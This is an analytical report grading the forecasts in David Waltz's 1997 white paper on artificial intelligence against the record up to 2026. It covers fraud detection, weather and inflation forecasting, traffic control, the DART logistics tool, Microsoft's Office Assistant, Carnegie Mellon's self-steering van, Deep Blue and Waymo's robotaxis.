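# David Waltz's 1997 white paper on the future of artificial intelligence, checked against what happened

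## What the paper says and which of its statements can be graded

In *Artificial Intelligence: Realizing the Ultimate Promises of Computing* (1997), the American computer scientist David Waltz told policy makers what artificial intelligence (AI) had achieved, where people would use it next, and what its researchers hoped to build in the long run. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, published the four-page paper in a booklet on research funding, and AI Magazine reprinted it that autumn. Waltz made more than a dozen forecasts but gave no dates for them. Almost thirty years later, most of them can be compared with the record, once it is clear what each one means.

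Waltz (1943–2012) already had a long career in AI when he wrote the white paper. *David L. Waltz, in Memoriam* (Gabriel, Finin and Sun, 2012) credits his 1972 MIT dissertation with creating the field of constraint propagation. His program worked out the three-dimensional shape of objects from a line drawing. It listed what each line might be, such as an edge or a shadow, and eliminated the options that were inconsistent with neighboring lines. In 1984 he joined Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers, where he and Craig Stanfill developed memory-based reasoning, a method that recognizes a new case by comparing it with a large store of old ones and needs no hand-written rules. In the New York Times obituary that *In Memoriam* (Gianchandani, 2012) reproduces, Google's Peter Norvig names "using memory rather than rules" as one of two changes that led to modern AI. Waltz moved to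 the NEC Research Institute in 1993 and was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, from 1997 to 1999.

### A booklet for Congress

The Computing Research Association advertised the booklet, *Computing Research: A National Investment for Leadership in the 21st Century*, as five case studies of how "modest federal investments" in fundamental research had created "multi-billion-dollar industries". James Gray of Microsoft wrote about databases, Edward McCracken of Silicon Graphics about computer graphics, William Joy of Sun Microsystems about RISC processors (chips designed with a small set of instructions), Vinton Cerf of MCI about networks, and Waltz about AI.

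Federal funding for computing research was in doubt. In *Congress considering HPCC Act renewal*, Edward Lazowska (1996) had reminded a House subcommittee that the law behind the main federal computing program would expire in less than a year. Lazowska, who chaired the government affairs committee of the Computing Research Association (CRA), also wrote the overview for the five case studies, *Computing Research* (1997), and warned there that the country was "in danger of killing the golden goose". According to the CRA's *1996-97 Annual Report* (1997), the first 2,000 copies of the case studies went to members, officials and other interested people, and both the CRA and government agencies used them to supplement testimony. The CRA's *1997-98 Annual Report* (1998) says that a second edition "continued to have influence" among people who work on research policy.

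Waltz wrote that AI was already producing a return, thanks to three decades of federal support, and that its largest goals would need decades more of that support. He may well have believed both claims, but both also suited the booklet's case for research money, which had to show that past spending had paid off and that important work remained. The slant is easiest to see in his list of spin-offs, where he credited laboratories "whose focus was AI" with first conceiving the mouse, email, hypertext, the laser printer and the personal computer. That claim is about where the inventors worked and doesn't show that AI methods produced the inventions.

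### Dating the text

Waltz's list of *Selected Papers* dates the paper to 1997, and AI Magazine's *Vol. 18 No. 3*, which carried the reprint, came out on September 15, 1997. The CRA's web version is nearly identical but has a 1996 copyright line. Yet Waltz wrote that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had "defeated" the world champion Garry Kasparov "in a landmark performance", and their famous match took place in May 1997, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Either someone updated the text after the copyright date or Waltz meant something other than that match.

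Waltz could easily have meant a game from an earlier match. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the opening game against Kasparov, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at regular time controls, though Kasparov won the match 4–2. A spectator at the opening game wrote in *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* that it was "a landmark event in the history of computing", which is close to Waltz's phrase. In December 1996 Jon Doyle and Tom Dean, whom Waltz thanked for their contributions to his paper, wrote more cautiously in *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence* that game-playing programs had "seriously challenged" the chess champion.

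Two other details narrow the date a little. Waltz mentioned Microsoft's Office 97, which makes a date early in 1996 unlikely, and his biographical note lists him as president-elect of the AAAI, so he had not yet taken office. However, Lazowska revised the booklet for its second edition and could easily have added a line about the May match. It is more likely that the sentence predates the match and turns one lost game into a defeat, but the evidence doesn't settle it. This hardly affects the grading, because on either reading the sentence describes something that had already happened, and the baseline for the forecasts is AI as it stood around the start of 1997.

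### The paper and the state of the field

Waltz began with AI at work in banks, telephone systems and office software. He wrote that AI was seldom a product by itself and mostly added knowledge and reasoning to existing products. He then described five demonstrations: a van that steered itself across the country, Deep Blue, a theorem prover, a program that told faint stars from galaxies, and a spoken interface for booking flights. Most of the forecasts about applications are in the next paragraph. Waltz went on to cover AI's spin-offs, its exchanges with psychology, linguistics and other disciplines, and, briefly, its history. He then gave four case studies from business: approving financial transactions, configuring computer orders, diagnosing faults and illnesses, and scheduling factories. The long-range goals appear only in the two closing paragraphs, headed "The Future".

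The history is mainly about expert systems, programs that reason from rules and facts written down from human experts, which had been the great commercial hope of the 1980s. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a standard textbook as saying that R1, the first commercial expert system, was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986 by configuring computer orders, and that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Growth then fell short of what investors expected. Waltz explained that experts' knowledge had proved very hard to identify and encode, and he called the result "some temporary disillusionment", which understated it. In *The Importance of Importance*, his presidential address to the AAAI, Waltz (1999) said the society's membership had dropped from 15,000 during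 the expert-systems craze to around 5,500.

Machine learning, in which a program improves from examples, was growing in 1997 but did not yet dominate the field. Doyle and Dean described a "sea-change" since about 1980, as researchers gave up toy problems and informal exploration for mathematics, careful experiments and tasks of realistic size. They pointed to neural networks (learning programs built from many simple connected units) that read Pap smears and recognized handwriting, but they gave at least as much room to expert systems and to diagnosis programs based on probability. The issue of AI Magazine that reprinted Waltz's paper has the same mixture. *Does Machine Learning Really Work?* (Mitchell, 1997) opens the issue with a sampling of recent successes. A few pages after Waltz's paper is a survey of ontology design, the craft of writing down the concepts of a subject so that a machine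 can reason about them. Waltz treated learning as one item in "a broad palette of mature technologies".

### Separating forecasts from reports

Much of the paper describes the world of 1997, and a description is not a forecast, whether it is accurate or inflated. The history and all four case studies are therefore not graded, even where Waltz wrote that the use of automatic scheduling "is exploding". A sentence counts as a forecast if it states what would happen after 1997, or if Waltz used it to present current work as a step toward something that did not yet exist.

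The second kind of statement is weaker. Waltz wrote that "work is progressing" on systems that converse, which strictly promises nothing. But he was asking Congress to pay for the work, so he presumably had a view on whether it could succeed.

The table sets out the forecasts in three groups, with the least that each could reasonably mean.

| Group | Forecast | Minimum reading |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that will spread | AI will increasingly monitor financial transactions | AI screens more transactions, or more kinds of them, than in 1997 |
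| | It will increasingly predict physical phenomena and economic trends | Working forecasters in both areas rely on AI more than they did in 1997 |
| | It will increasingly control regional transportation systems | AI makes operating decisions, in regular service, for a network at least the size of a city's |
| | It will increasingly plan military and industrial operations | Commanders and managers act on plans that AI drafted, more often than in 1997 |
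| | AI will spread into nearly all industrial, governmental and consumer applications | AI is in use in almost every broad line of industry, government work and consumer product, though not in every firm or program |
| Abilities under development | The five demonstrations point to more impressive capabilities | In each of the five areas a later system clearly outdoes the one Waltz described |
| | Systems will converse in natural language | People hold extended dialogues with a machine, beyond single questions and answers |
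| | Systems will perceive and respond to their surroundings | Machines act on what they sense in places that nobody arranged for them |
| | Systems will encode all human knowledge and expertise and give useful access to it | A system gives useful answers across most fields of knowledge |
| Timing and means | The "ultimate promises" are still decades away | Nobody fulfills them within twenty years |
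| | Reaching them will take sustained fundamental research | The decisive advances grew out of long-running research, beyond ordinary product development |
| | Research on common sense, knowledge representation, perception, learning and planning will yield smarter and entirely new applications | Later applications trace back to work in these areas |
| | AI will spread as computers become cheaper, smaller and more powerful | Better hardware made important later applications possible |
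| | AI will go on producing spin-off technologies | AI research after 1997 led to some widely used technology outside AI |

Waltz also quoted, with approval, a vision that Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, published in 1977. Newell imagined roads, homes and even clothes full of systems that protect people and extend their abilities. Because the vision is Newell's, this report does not grade it, but uses it to illustrate what Waltz meant by consumer applications.

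The paper's only time frame is "decades away", which Waltz applied only to the ultimate promises: designing intelligent artifacts, understanding human intelligence, and understanding intelligence in the abstract. He presumably expected the applications sooner, so an application still missing in December 2026 counts against him. He did give dates elsewhere. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and one of them is Waltz's.

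Undated forecasts are safer for the forecaster because they are harder to prove wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) notes that a forecasting target usually has to be "well specified and unambiguously evaluable" to be of value. Its good example is from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in 1995 plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly got 1997 as the year a program would pass Kasparov. A forecast worded with "increasingly" is much harder to check than one that gives a year, and Waltz seems to have seen the advantage for the forecaster. In his presidential address he observed that AI researchers' predictions had become "much more muted" and said he didn't expect them to cause trouble.

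### Rules for grading

Each forecast gets one of four grades. It is borne out if the minimum reading holds by December 2026 and the result goes clearly beyond what existed in 1997. It is partly borne out if only part of what Waltz named has come about, or if the change only continues a trend already under way. It is not borne out if the record contradicts it, or if what he forecast had not arrived by the time he implied. It is too vague to grade if no plausible outcome could have counted against it.

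Reading every verb in its weakest sense favors Waltz. To balance that, a prediction that an existing trend would continue earns only partial credit. Anyone could have predicted in 1997 that banks would run more software. Such predictions still earn some credit because trends in AI were never guaranteed to continue. In 1987, extrapolating from the growth of expert systems would have led to a prediction that every city would have a company selling them, which did not happen.

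Different kinds of claim need different evidence. A claim about an application needs evidence of regular use from official statistics, surveys or operators' records. A pilot project or a vendor's brochure shows only that someone tried the application. A claim about an ability needs a public test or a measured performance, and one good demonstration can be enough because the claim is only that machines can do the task at all.

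Old forecasts are easy to misjudge even with rules like these, partly because they are often quoted out of context. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but Muehlhauser found that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. An even better-known prediction, that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years, is attributed to Marvin Minsky in a 1970 Life magazine article. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The subtitle of Waltz's paper is similarly easy to misread, because it includes the phrase "superhuman reasoning", which sounds like a forecast of superintelligence. In the body of the paper, Waltz uses "superhuman" to describe the accuracy of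 the star classifier and the expertise of programs that configure computer orders, and then once more, in brackets and after "possibly", among the ultimate goals.

Hindsight is harder to guard against. Muehlhauser thought the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI was largely right, but admitted he could never know how it would have read to someone who didn't know what happened in the next fifty years. Similarly, anyone who has used a chatbot is likely to read chatbots into Waltz's line about conversation. The best remedy is to grade his forecasts by standards from the period. Doyle and Dean wrote in 1996 that a system working with people would need "extended dialogues that progressively clarify and enrich the depth of understanding", whereas the systems of the day managed single correct sentences. This report uses that requirement as the minimum reading of Waltz's conversation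 forecast. For his perception forecast, it uses their description of the world a machine must cope with as messy and impossible to anticipate completely.

The grades also depend on how AI is defined. If the term covers all clever software, every forecast comes true, and if it excludes whatever has become routine, none does. The definition was already disputed when Waltz wrote. The AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection of workshop papers, opens with one called "Does Deep Blue use AI?". Doyle and Dean refused to define the field by its methods or membership, and they denied that any list of topics could define it. Their list of research areas is still the best available guide to what Waltz's readers would have accepted as AI. This report therefore counts a system as AI if it learns from data, reasons from stored knowledge, searches for plans or decisions, or interprets language,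 speech or images. That includes Deep Blue and 1980s expert systems but not spreadsheets.

### One forecast worked through

The statement that AI systems will increasingly monitor financial transactions is easy to meet. "Increasingly" requires only that AI screen more transactions, or more kinds of them, than it did in 1997. To "monitor" them, the software has to watch and flag, but a person may still decide.

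This forecast is hard to grade because AI was already doing some of this work in 1997. Waltz reported that banks, card companies and the US government were using it to catch fraud and speed up approvals, with daily volumes in the billions, and Doyle and Dean listed credit authorization and the detection of money laundering among expert systems in use. If the only change on record were that the same institutions now run the same checks on more payments, the forecast would be only partly borne out. Full credit requires a change in kind, such as AI being used on markets or types of payment where it was not used in 1997, or becoming the normal method where it had been one option among several.

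This forecast also depends on what counts as AI. A bank is using AI if it compares each payment with a learned profile of the customer, or if its program reasons from investigators' written rules, even if that method looks old-fashioned now. Simply holding every transfer above a fixed sum doesn't count. Evidence should come from supervisors, central banks or the payment networks' own figures, because companies that sell fraud detection have a strong incentive to call it AI. The forecast could also have failed if banks had found that learned profiles raised too many false alarms and gone back to simple limits and human clerks.

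## Applications: finance, prediction, transport, planning and everyday use

### Watching payments

Waltz forecast that AI systems would "increasingly monitor financial transactions". The US Department of Commerce had already found banks using neural networks to detect fraud, as it reported in *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994). In the method Waltz described, a learning program builds a profile of each customer's habits, and the system then looks for payments that don't fit it and may disable the card.

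A profile is a running summary of how much a customer usually spends, where, at what hours and how often. Software measures how far each new payment departs from the profile, and a model trained on past frauds turns the differences into a risk score. A $900 camera bought abroad at three in the morning scores high for someone who mostly buys groceries and low for a frequent traveler. The bank decides which scores trigger a text message and which block the payment.

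False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting fraud, because fraud is rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. In a million payments, it catches 800 frauds and flags 9,990 honest payments, so about 93% of its alarms are wrong. Better profiles lower that percentage, so banks kept improving them instead of returning to fixed spending limits.

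The forecast is borne out, since AI is now used against a different kind of fraud as well as to run the same checks on more payments. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported in November 2024 that 75% of the British financial firms they surveyed used AI, and about a third used it against fraud. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering about $1 billion in check fraud in fiscal year 2024. Since 2023 Mastercard has also scored transfers between British bank accounts to detect scams that trick people into sending money. Unlike the stolen card payments of 1997, these transfers are made by the real account holder, so the sender's profile isn't enough, and the model also examines the receiving account and its links to earlier scams.

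### Weather and the economy

Waltz made a single forecast about predicting "physical phenomena and economic trends", but the two kinds of prediction have gone so differently that they need separate grades.

In 1997 the major weather services made forecasts by dividing the atmosphere into cells and solving physical equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model is instead trained on decades of past weather and does not solve those equations when it makes a forecast. Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting*, trained Google DeepMind's GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and feeds that prediction back in until it reaches ten days. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based model, run by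 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time tested.

Weather agencies soon put learned models into official use. In February 2025 the European Centre began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, and reported that AIFS was better on many measures, by up to 20%. The US weather agency, NOAA, put learned global models into operation that December.

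AI weather forecasting still depends on physics. AIFS needs the physics-based system to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, and the reconstructed weather that these models learn from comes partly from a physics model. AIFS also started out on a coarser grid than the physics-based system, about 28 kilometers compared with 9. But Waltz said only that AI would increasingly predict such things, and this half of the forecast has clearly come true.

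Economic forecasting has changed much less. According to the Commerce Department's assessment, again the baseline here, brokerage houses were using neural networks to predict stock movements. Central banks and academics have since tested machine learning for forecasting inflation and growth, with respectable results. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, Medeiros and colleagues (2021) compared many methods on US inflation and got the best results from a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the data and the candidate variables. It was consistently more accurate than the standard benchmarks.

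*Density Forecasts of Inflation* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2023), a study from the European Central Bank, found a relative of the random forest competitive with the best linear models and with surveys of forecasters. This is a weaker result than the weather models achieved. The study also described the bank's own models as overwhelmingly linear, so AI had not displaced the older methods there by 2023.

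Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used Google's language model PaLM to make retrospective forecasts of inflation for 2019 to 2023. Its errors were mostly smaller than those of a well-known survey of professional forecasters. This is weak evidence that language models can predict inflation, because PaLM's training text covered much of that period. The prompts told it to use only information available at the time, but nobody can be sure that it did.

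The gap between weather and economic forecasting is most likely due to data. Thirty-nine years of weather at six-hour steps gives about 57,000 snapshots of the whole planet, whereas monthly inflation since 1960 gives about 800 numbers. The physical laws behind the weather also stay the same, while governments and central banks keep changing the rules of the economy. The economic half of the forecast was partly right, since economists use AI more than they did in 1997, usually as an additional model alongside the old ones.

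### Traffic and trains

Waltz expected AI to "control regional transportation systems". The Commerce Department's assessment already listed traffic management, airport gate scheduling, railroad planning and matching barges to tow boats among commercial uses of AI. Most of these are planning aids, whereas fulfilling the forecast would require a system that runs a city's network itself.

Waltz's traffic forecast is hard to judge because Sydney and London had signals that responded to road sensors long before 1997. These systems lengthen or shorten green lights according to formulas that engineers wrote, and it is debatable whether that counts as AI. If it does, Waltz was forecasting more of something that already existed. Otherwise, the forecast has to be checked against newer systems, few of which run a whole city.

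The best documented of these is Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University. A computer at each intersection predicts when groups of vehicles will arrive, searches for the sequence of green lights that minimizes total waiting time, and sends traffic forecasts to neighboring intersections. Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, tested it at nine intersections in Pittsburgh and cut travel times by about 25%. The trial covered much less than a region, although the city later extended the system. Google's Green Light project has reached more cities, but it only recommends signal timings to engineers, who decide whether to use them.

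Hangzhou in China comes closest to what Waltz described. Alibaba's City Brain has adjusted traffic signals there since the late 2010s, and the company reported that travel times in the pilot area fell by about 15%, though this is its own figure for its own showcase. Driverless metro lines, which Lille has had since 1983, are weaker evidence because they mostly follow fixed control rules. The forecast is partly borne out, but it is the weakest of Waltz's application forecasts. Self-driving cars, which belong with his demonstrations, got further by controlling one vehicle at a time.

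### DART and the planning of operations

Waltz cited the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a logistics program from the Gulf War of 1990–91, as evidence that AI could "plan military and industrial operations". According to Waltz, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had reported that DART "completely repaid its three decades of investment in AI research". This claim is about the past, so it isn't graded here, but it matters for the baseline and people still repeat it.

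Three of DART's builders, Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), wrote in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* that DARPA had conceived it as a testbed for new planning research. When the US Transportation Command needed help with Operation Desert Shield, the team developed it hurriedly that autumn, and the command and its European counterpart used it that winter.

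Planners used DART to work on the large databases that list what an operation plan has to move. They could display a list on a map, edit it, run a simulation of the available ships and aircraft, see where the plan failed, and try again. DART and another new system cut the time between running a simulation and acting on its results to minutes, from a delay "often measured in days" with the older systems.

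It is unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Berliner and colleagues wrote that the planning functions DART supported "are not new capabilities", and that the main trouble with the old systems was a lack of modern tools. They listed the benefits as faster workstations, a graphical interface, a relational database, an open design and an integrated set of planning functions. They also credited "intelligent systems technologies" with helping planners ask what-if questions and find errors. Still, any competent modernization of the Transportation Command's software would have brought much of the same speed.

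The payback claim predates Waltz's paper. The Commerce Department's 1994 assessment said DART had "reportedly" more than offset all the money that DARPA had put into AI in 30 years. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited that assessment but left out "reportedly" and wrote that DART had repaid all of the US government's investment in AI. Waltz returned to the narrower version, about DARPA's investment alone, and attributed the claim to DARPA. None of the three estimated how much DART had saved.

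A rough test can start from the budget tables in the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, which put DARPA's spending on AI research at about $735 million for 1984 to 1988 alone. More than half of that went through the Strategic Computing Program, which also paid for hardware. Without that program, the total is still about $300 million for five of the 30 years. For comparison, *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* puts the cost of a typical mission at $280,000 and the number of missions at more than 25,000.

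| What DART would have had to repay | Amount | Equivalent in airlift missions | Share of 25,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's AI research, 1984–88 | $735 million | about 2,600 | about 10% |
| The same without Strategic Computing | $300 million | about 1,070 | about 4% |
| The planning program that produced DART, 1989–98 | $66 million | about 240 | about 1% |

So to repay even five years of DARPA's AI budget, DART would have had to save the equivalent of one airlift mission in ten. It arrived months into the operation, and the airlift had its own scheduling system, ADANS, built by the Military Airlift Command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. But DART also covered sea transport, so large savings can't be ruled out.

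The war's history also casts doubt on the Commerce Department's statement that DART "solved the logistical nightmare" of moving forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. In an Army thesis on VII Corps, which made that move, Hamilton found that the corps deployed without a contingency plan and at first discounted transport planning. As the deployment faltered, the Army's commander in Europe ordered his own staff to take over. A tool that saved planners days of work could easily have helped without solving the problem. The payback claim is unproven, though DART may well have repaid the $66 million that Tate gives for its parent program, which would be a good result.

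The baseline, then, is a program that helped officers edit and test plans they had made themselves. There is little public evidence that commanders now act on plans drafted by AI. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*, a research topic for US officers that cites a 2023 thesis, still treats how AI could help use the data in old transport systems as an open question, and it mentions DART as a past success. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit hired the company Scale AI to build planning software called Thunderforge for the commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, but the contract was for a prototype.

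Industry is further along. Manufacturing already supplied about a quarter of the commercial applications in the Commerce Department's survey, including scheduling, and Waltz described schedulers that could revise a factory's plans when orders changed. In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had just deployed its millionth warehouse robot and that a single AI model, DeepFleet, would coordinate the robots' movements and cut their travel time by 10%. The figures are Amazon's own, but it was describing its own operations and had no scheduling product to sell. The forecast as a whole has partly come true, mostly in industry.

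### "Nearly all" applications

Waltz's broadest forecast was that AI would "spread into nearly all industrial, governmental, and consumer applications". Whether it did depends heavily on what one counts.

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The overall figure is higher for workers, with 53% of US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Only 16% use it daily, so the figure for workers depends on how often someone has to use AI to count as a user.

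The Commerce Department estimated that 70–80% of Fortune 500 firms were already using AI "to varying degrees" in the early 1990s, before Waltz wrote. That share isn't directly comparable with the quarter of businesses using AI in 2026, because most businesses today are small, and a giant corporation counted as a user in 1994 even if it had only one expert system in one factory. The world market for AI systems in 1993 was about $900 million.

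Waltz wrote about applications, meaning kinds of software and product, so surveys that count the firms or workers using AI don't quite measure what he described. They also miss AI that people don't notice, and Waltz stressed that most AI is built into other products. For example, a café owner who tells the Census Bureau that the business doesn't use AI probably takes card payments screened by a machine-learning model and has an email account with a machine-learning spam filter.

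In 1994 the Commerce Department complained that nobody collected comprehensive data on federal use of AI. Agencies have since had to publish inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, counted the entries for 11 agencies and found that the total rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The inventories show little about how much work each system does, but they do show how widely AI has spread, which is what Waltz's forecast was about.

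The forecast has come true on the minimum reading, but it has not done so yet if "nearly all" means nearly all firms.

Newell's vision of smart surroundings, which Waltz took from "a 1977 article", shows what Waltz had in mind for consumers. The likely source is "Fairytales", a two-page piece that dblp's *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 60* (1976) lists for November 1976 and that AI Magazine's *Vol. 13 No. 4* (1992) reprinted after Newell's death. In it, Newell imagined an enchanted land where brakes know how to stop on wet pavement and bridges look after the people crossing them. The match is good but not certain, and if it is right, Waltz's date is a year late.

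Newell's vehicles have arrived in the modest form he described. Twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their light vehicles in the United States, and all of them had done so by the end of 2023. Japanese firms were already putting fuzzy logic, which reasons with degrees of truth, into appliances such as washing machines and camcorders in the early 1990s. Homes and offices have plenty of AI, but it is mostly in phones, speakers and computers rather than in the buildings themselves. Some bridges carry sensors, but few bridges protect anyone in Newell's sense, and smart clothes remain a novelty.

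### Two examples from 1997, followed forward

Waltz cited two products as examples of AI already in use, the Intellipath system for diagnosing disease from tissue samples and the Office Assistant in Microsoft's Office 97. He did not mention the connection between them. Intellipath was the commercial form of a research program called Pathfinder, and two of Pathfinder's creators, Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman, later joined Microsoft and worked on the research behind the Office Assistant.

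A pathologist using Intellipath looked through the microscope and typed in the features they saw. The program calculated the probability of each disease and suggested which feature to check next. Current systems analyze the image directly. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a randomized trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, guided by the AI's marks. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in this group than in the group with standard double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration listed more than 1,200 authorized medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. Nearly all of these devices still "assist" physicians, as Waltz said AI did in 1997.

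The Office Assistant, remembered mainly for its animated paperclip, fared less well. Waltz wrote that it gave "customized help by means of decision-theoretic reasoning". Decision theory weighs an action's possible gains and losses by their probabilities. Suppose a program estimates that a user wants help with probability *p*, that a welcome tip saves the user *b* seconds, and that an unwelcome one wastes *c* seconds. It should interrupt only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a good tip saves 60 seconds and a bad one wastes 15, the program should interrupt when *p* is above 0.2.

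Microsoft's researchers had built a prototype that used this kind of reasoning. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes how it monitored people using Excel. From signs such as a search through several menus followed by a pause, it estimated the probability of each of about 40 problems and the probability that the user would welcome help. It offered help when the probability that help was welcome passed a threshold that the user could adjust. The team also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing benefits against drawbacks.

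They had good reason to be careful about interrupting. In an early study, experts in another room watched people's screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. When the advice was wrong, users often took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as proof that they had guessed right, and kept giving bad advice.

The product left out most of that caution. Horvitz and colleagues say the Office Assistant kept no lasting profile of the user, ignored the user's skill level and considered only the most recent actions. It did use Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, but only when the user asked for help. The method of offering help according to its likelihood or expected benefit "was not employed".

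The interruptions that made the paperclip notorious came from hand-written rules. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team added "a relatively simple rule-based system" to bring the character forward with tips, and that the researchers had worried it would distract people. Waltz was right that the Assistant contained serious AI, but the decision-theoretic part he described was in the prototype, and Microsoft left it out of the product. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. In late 2023 it began selling large companies Copilot, a language-model assistant for the same programs.

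## Abilities: five demonstrations and three research aims

### The van from Carnegie Mellon

Waltz described five research projects that he thought pointed toward "even more impressive future capabilities". The first was a van fitted out at Carnegie Mellon University. In his account, a computer system funded by DARPA drove it for "all but 52 of the 2849 miles" from Washington to San Diego, averaging 63 miles an hour.

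The mileage is right. Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem made the trip in July 1995, and *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015) gives the same numbers, which come to 98.2% of the way. Waltz gave a higher figure in his 1998 address, *The Importance of Importance*. He said "all but 30 miles", or 98.9%, which matches none of the project's own accounts.

The word "drove" is more misleading, because the computer only steered. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*, the researchers worked the throttle and brake, so they controlled the average speed. Pomerleau and Jochem (1996), in *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering*, modestly described the system as one that "helps automobile drivers steer".

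It is also doubtful that DARPA funded the trip itself. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute names Delco Electronics, AssistWare Technology and the university as sponsors. Jochem remembers no real sponsor. He recalls that the team had a little money from the university and some donated equipment, and sold T-shirts at $10 each to help pay for food and hotels. But Jochem and Baluja (1993) acknowledge in *Massively Parallel, Adaptive, Color Image Processing for Autonomous Road Following* that DARPA partly sponsored the group's earlier work on road following, so Waltz could fairly have credited the agency with supporting the research behind the van.

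The steering program, RALPH, used one video camera. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) explains that the program turned each image into a view from above and looked for the curve along which the visible edges were sharpest. Lane markings, pavement joints and the edge of the shoulder all run along the road, so RALPH could use whichever were visible. But the researchers had to take the wheel on new pavement without markings and in low sun or shadow, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

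In August 1997 the same group showed cars that also controlled their speed and brakes, in the car-pool lanes of a San Diego freeway. One car detected an orange construction barrel in its lane and swerved around it. But the team had set up the scenario so that lane changes would be easy.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, though remote staff can help a car in trouble. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that it provides more than half a million rides a week. Regulators' data support a figure of that size. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone.

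Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an estimate of crashes unreported to the police, and without it the reduction would be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study of four cities and found a 68% reduction in all crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the advantage was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and that Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, on a small sample.

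Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, the roads RALPH was known for driving on. On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had offered them in only five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two recalls followed, covering all 4,488 vehicles, one of them because the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Handling real roadworks is much harder than the 1997 demonstration, a rehearsed swerve around one barrel.

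### Chess, and why driving took longer

Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, then won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. It won by examining around 200 million positions a second. Ordinary phones now run programs that play better than any human.

Waltz did not think this success would carry over to other games. In *The Importance of Importance* he said people judge a chess position largely by recognizing patterns, and that computers had beaten them "in a very different fashion". Go has far more possible moves and depends even more on such judgments, so he expected its champions to be safe from computers for some time. They were for almost 18 years, until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

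Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov 15 months after first beating him in a game. Autonomous driving took far longer. Pomerleau recalls that in 1995 the team thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the team's 1995 trip, and freeways remain a problem 31 years after it.

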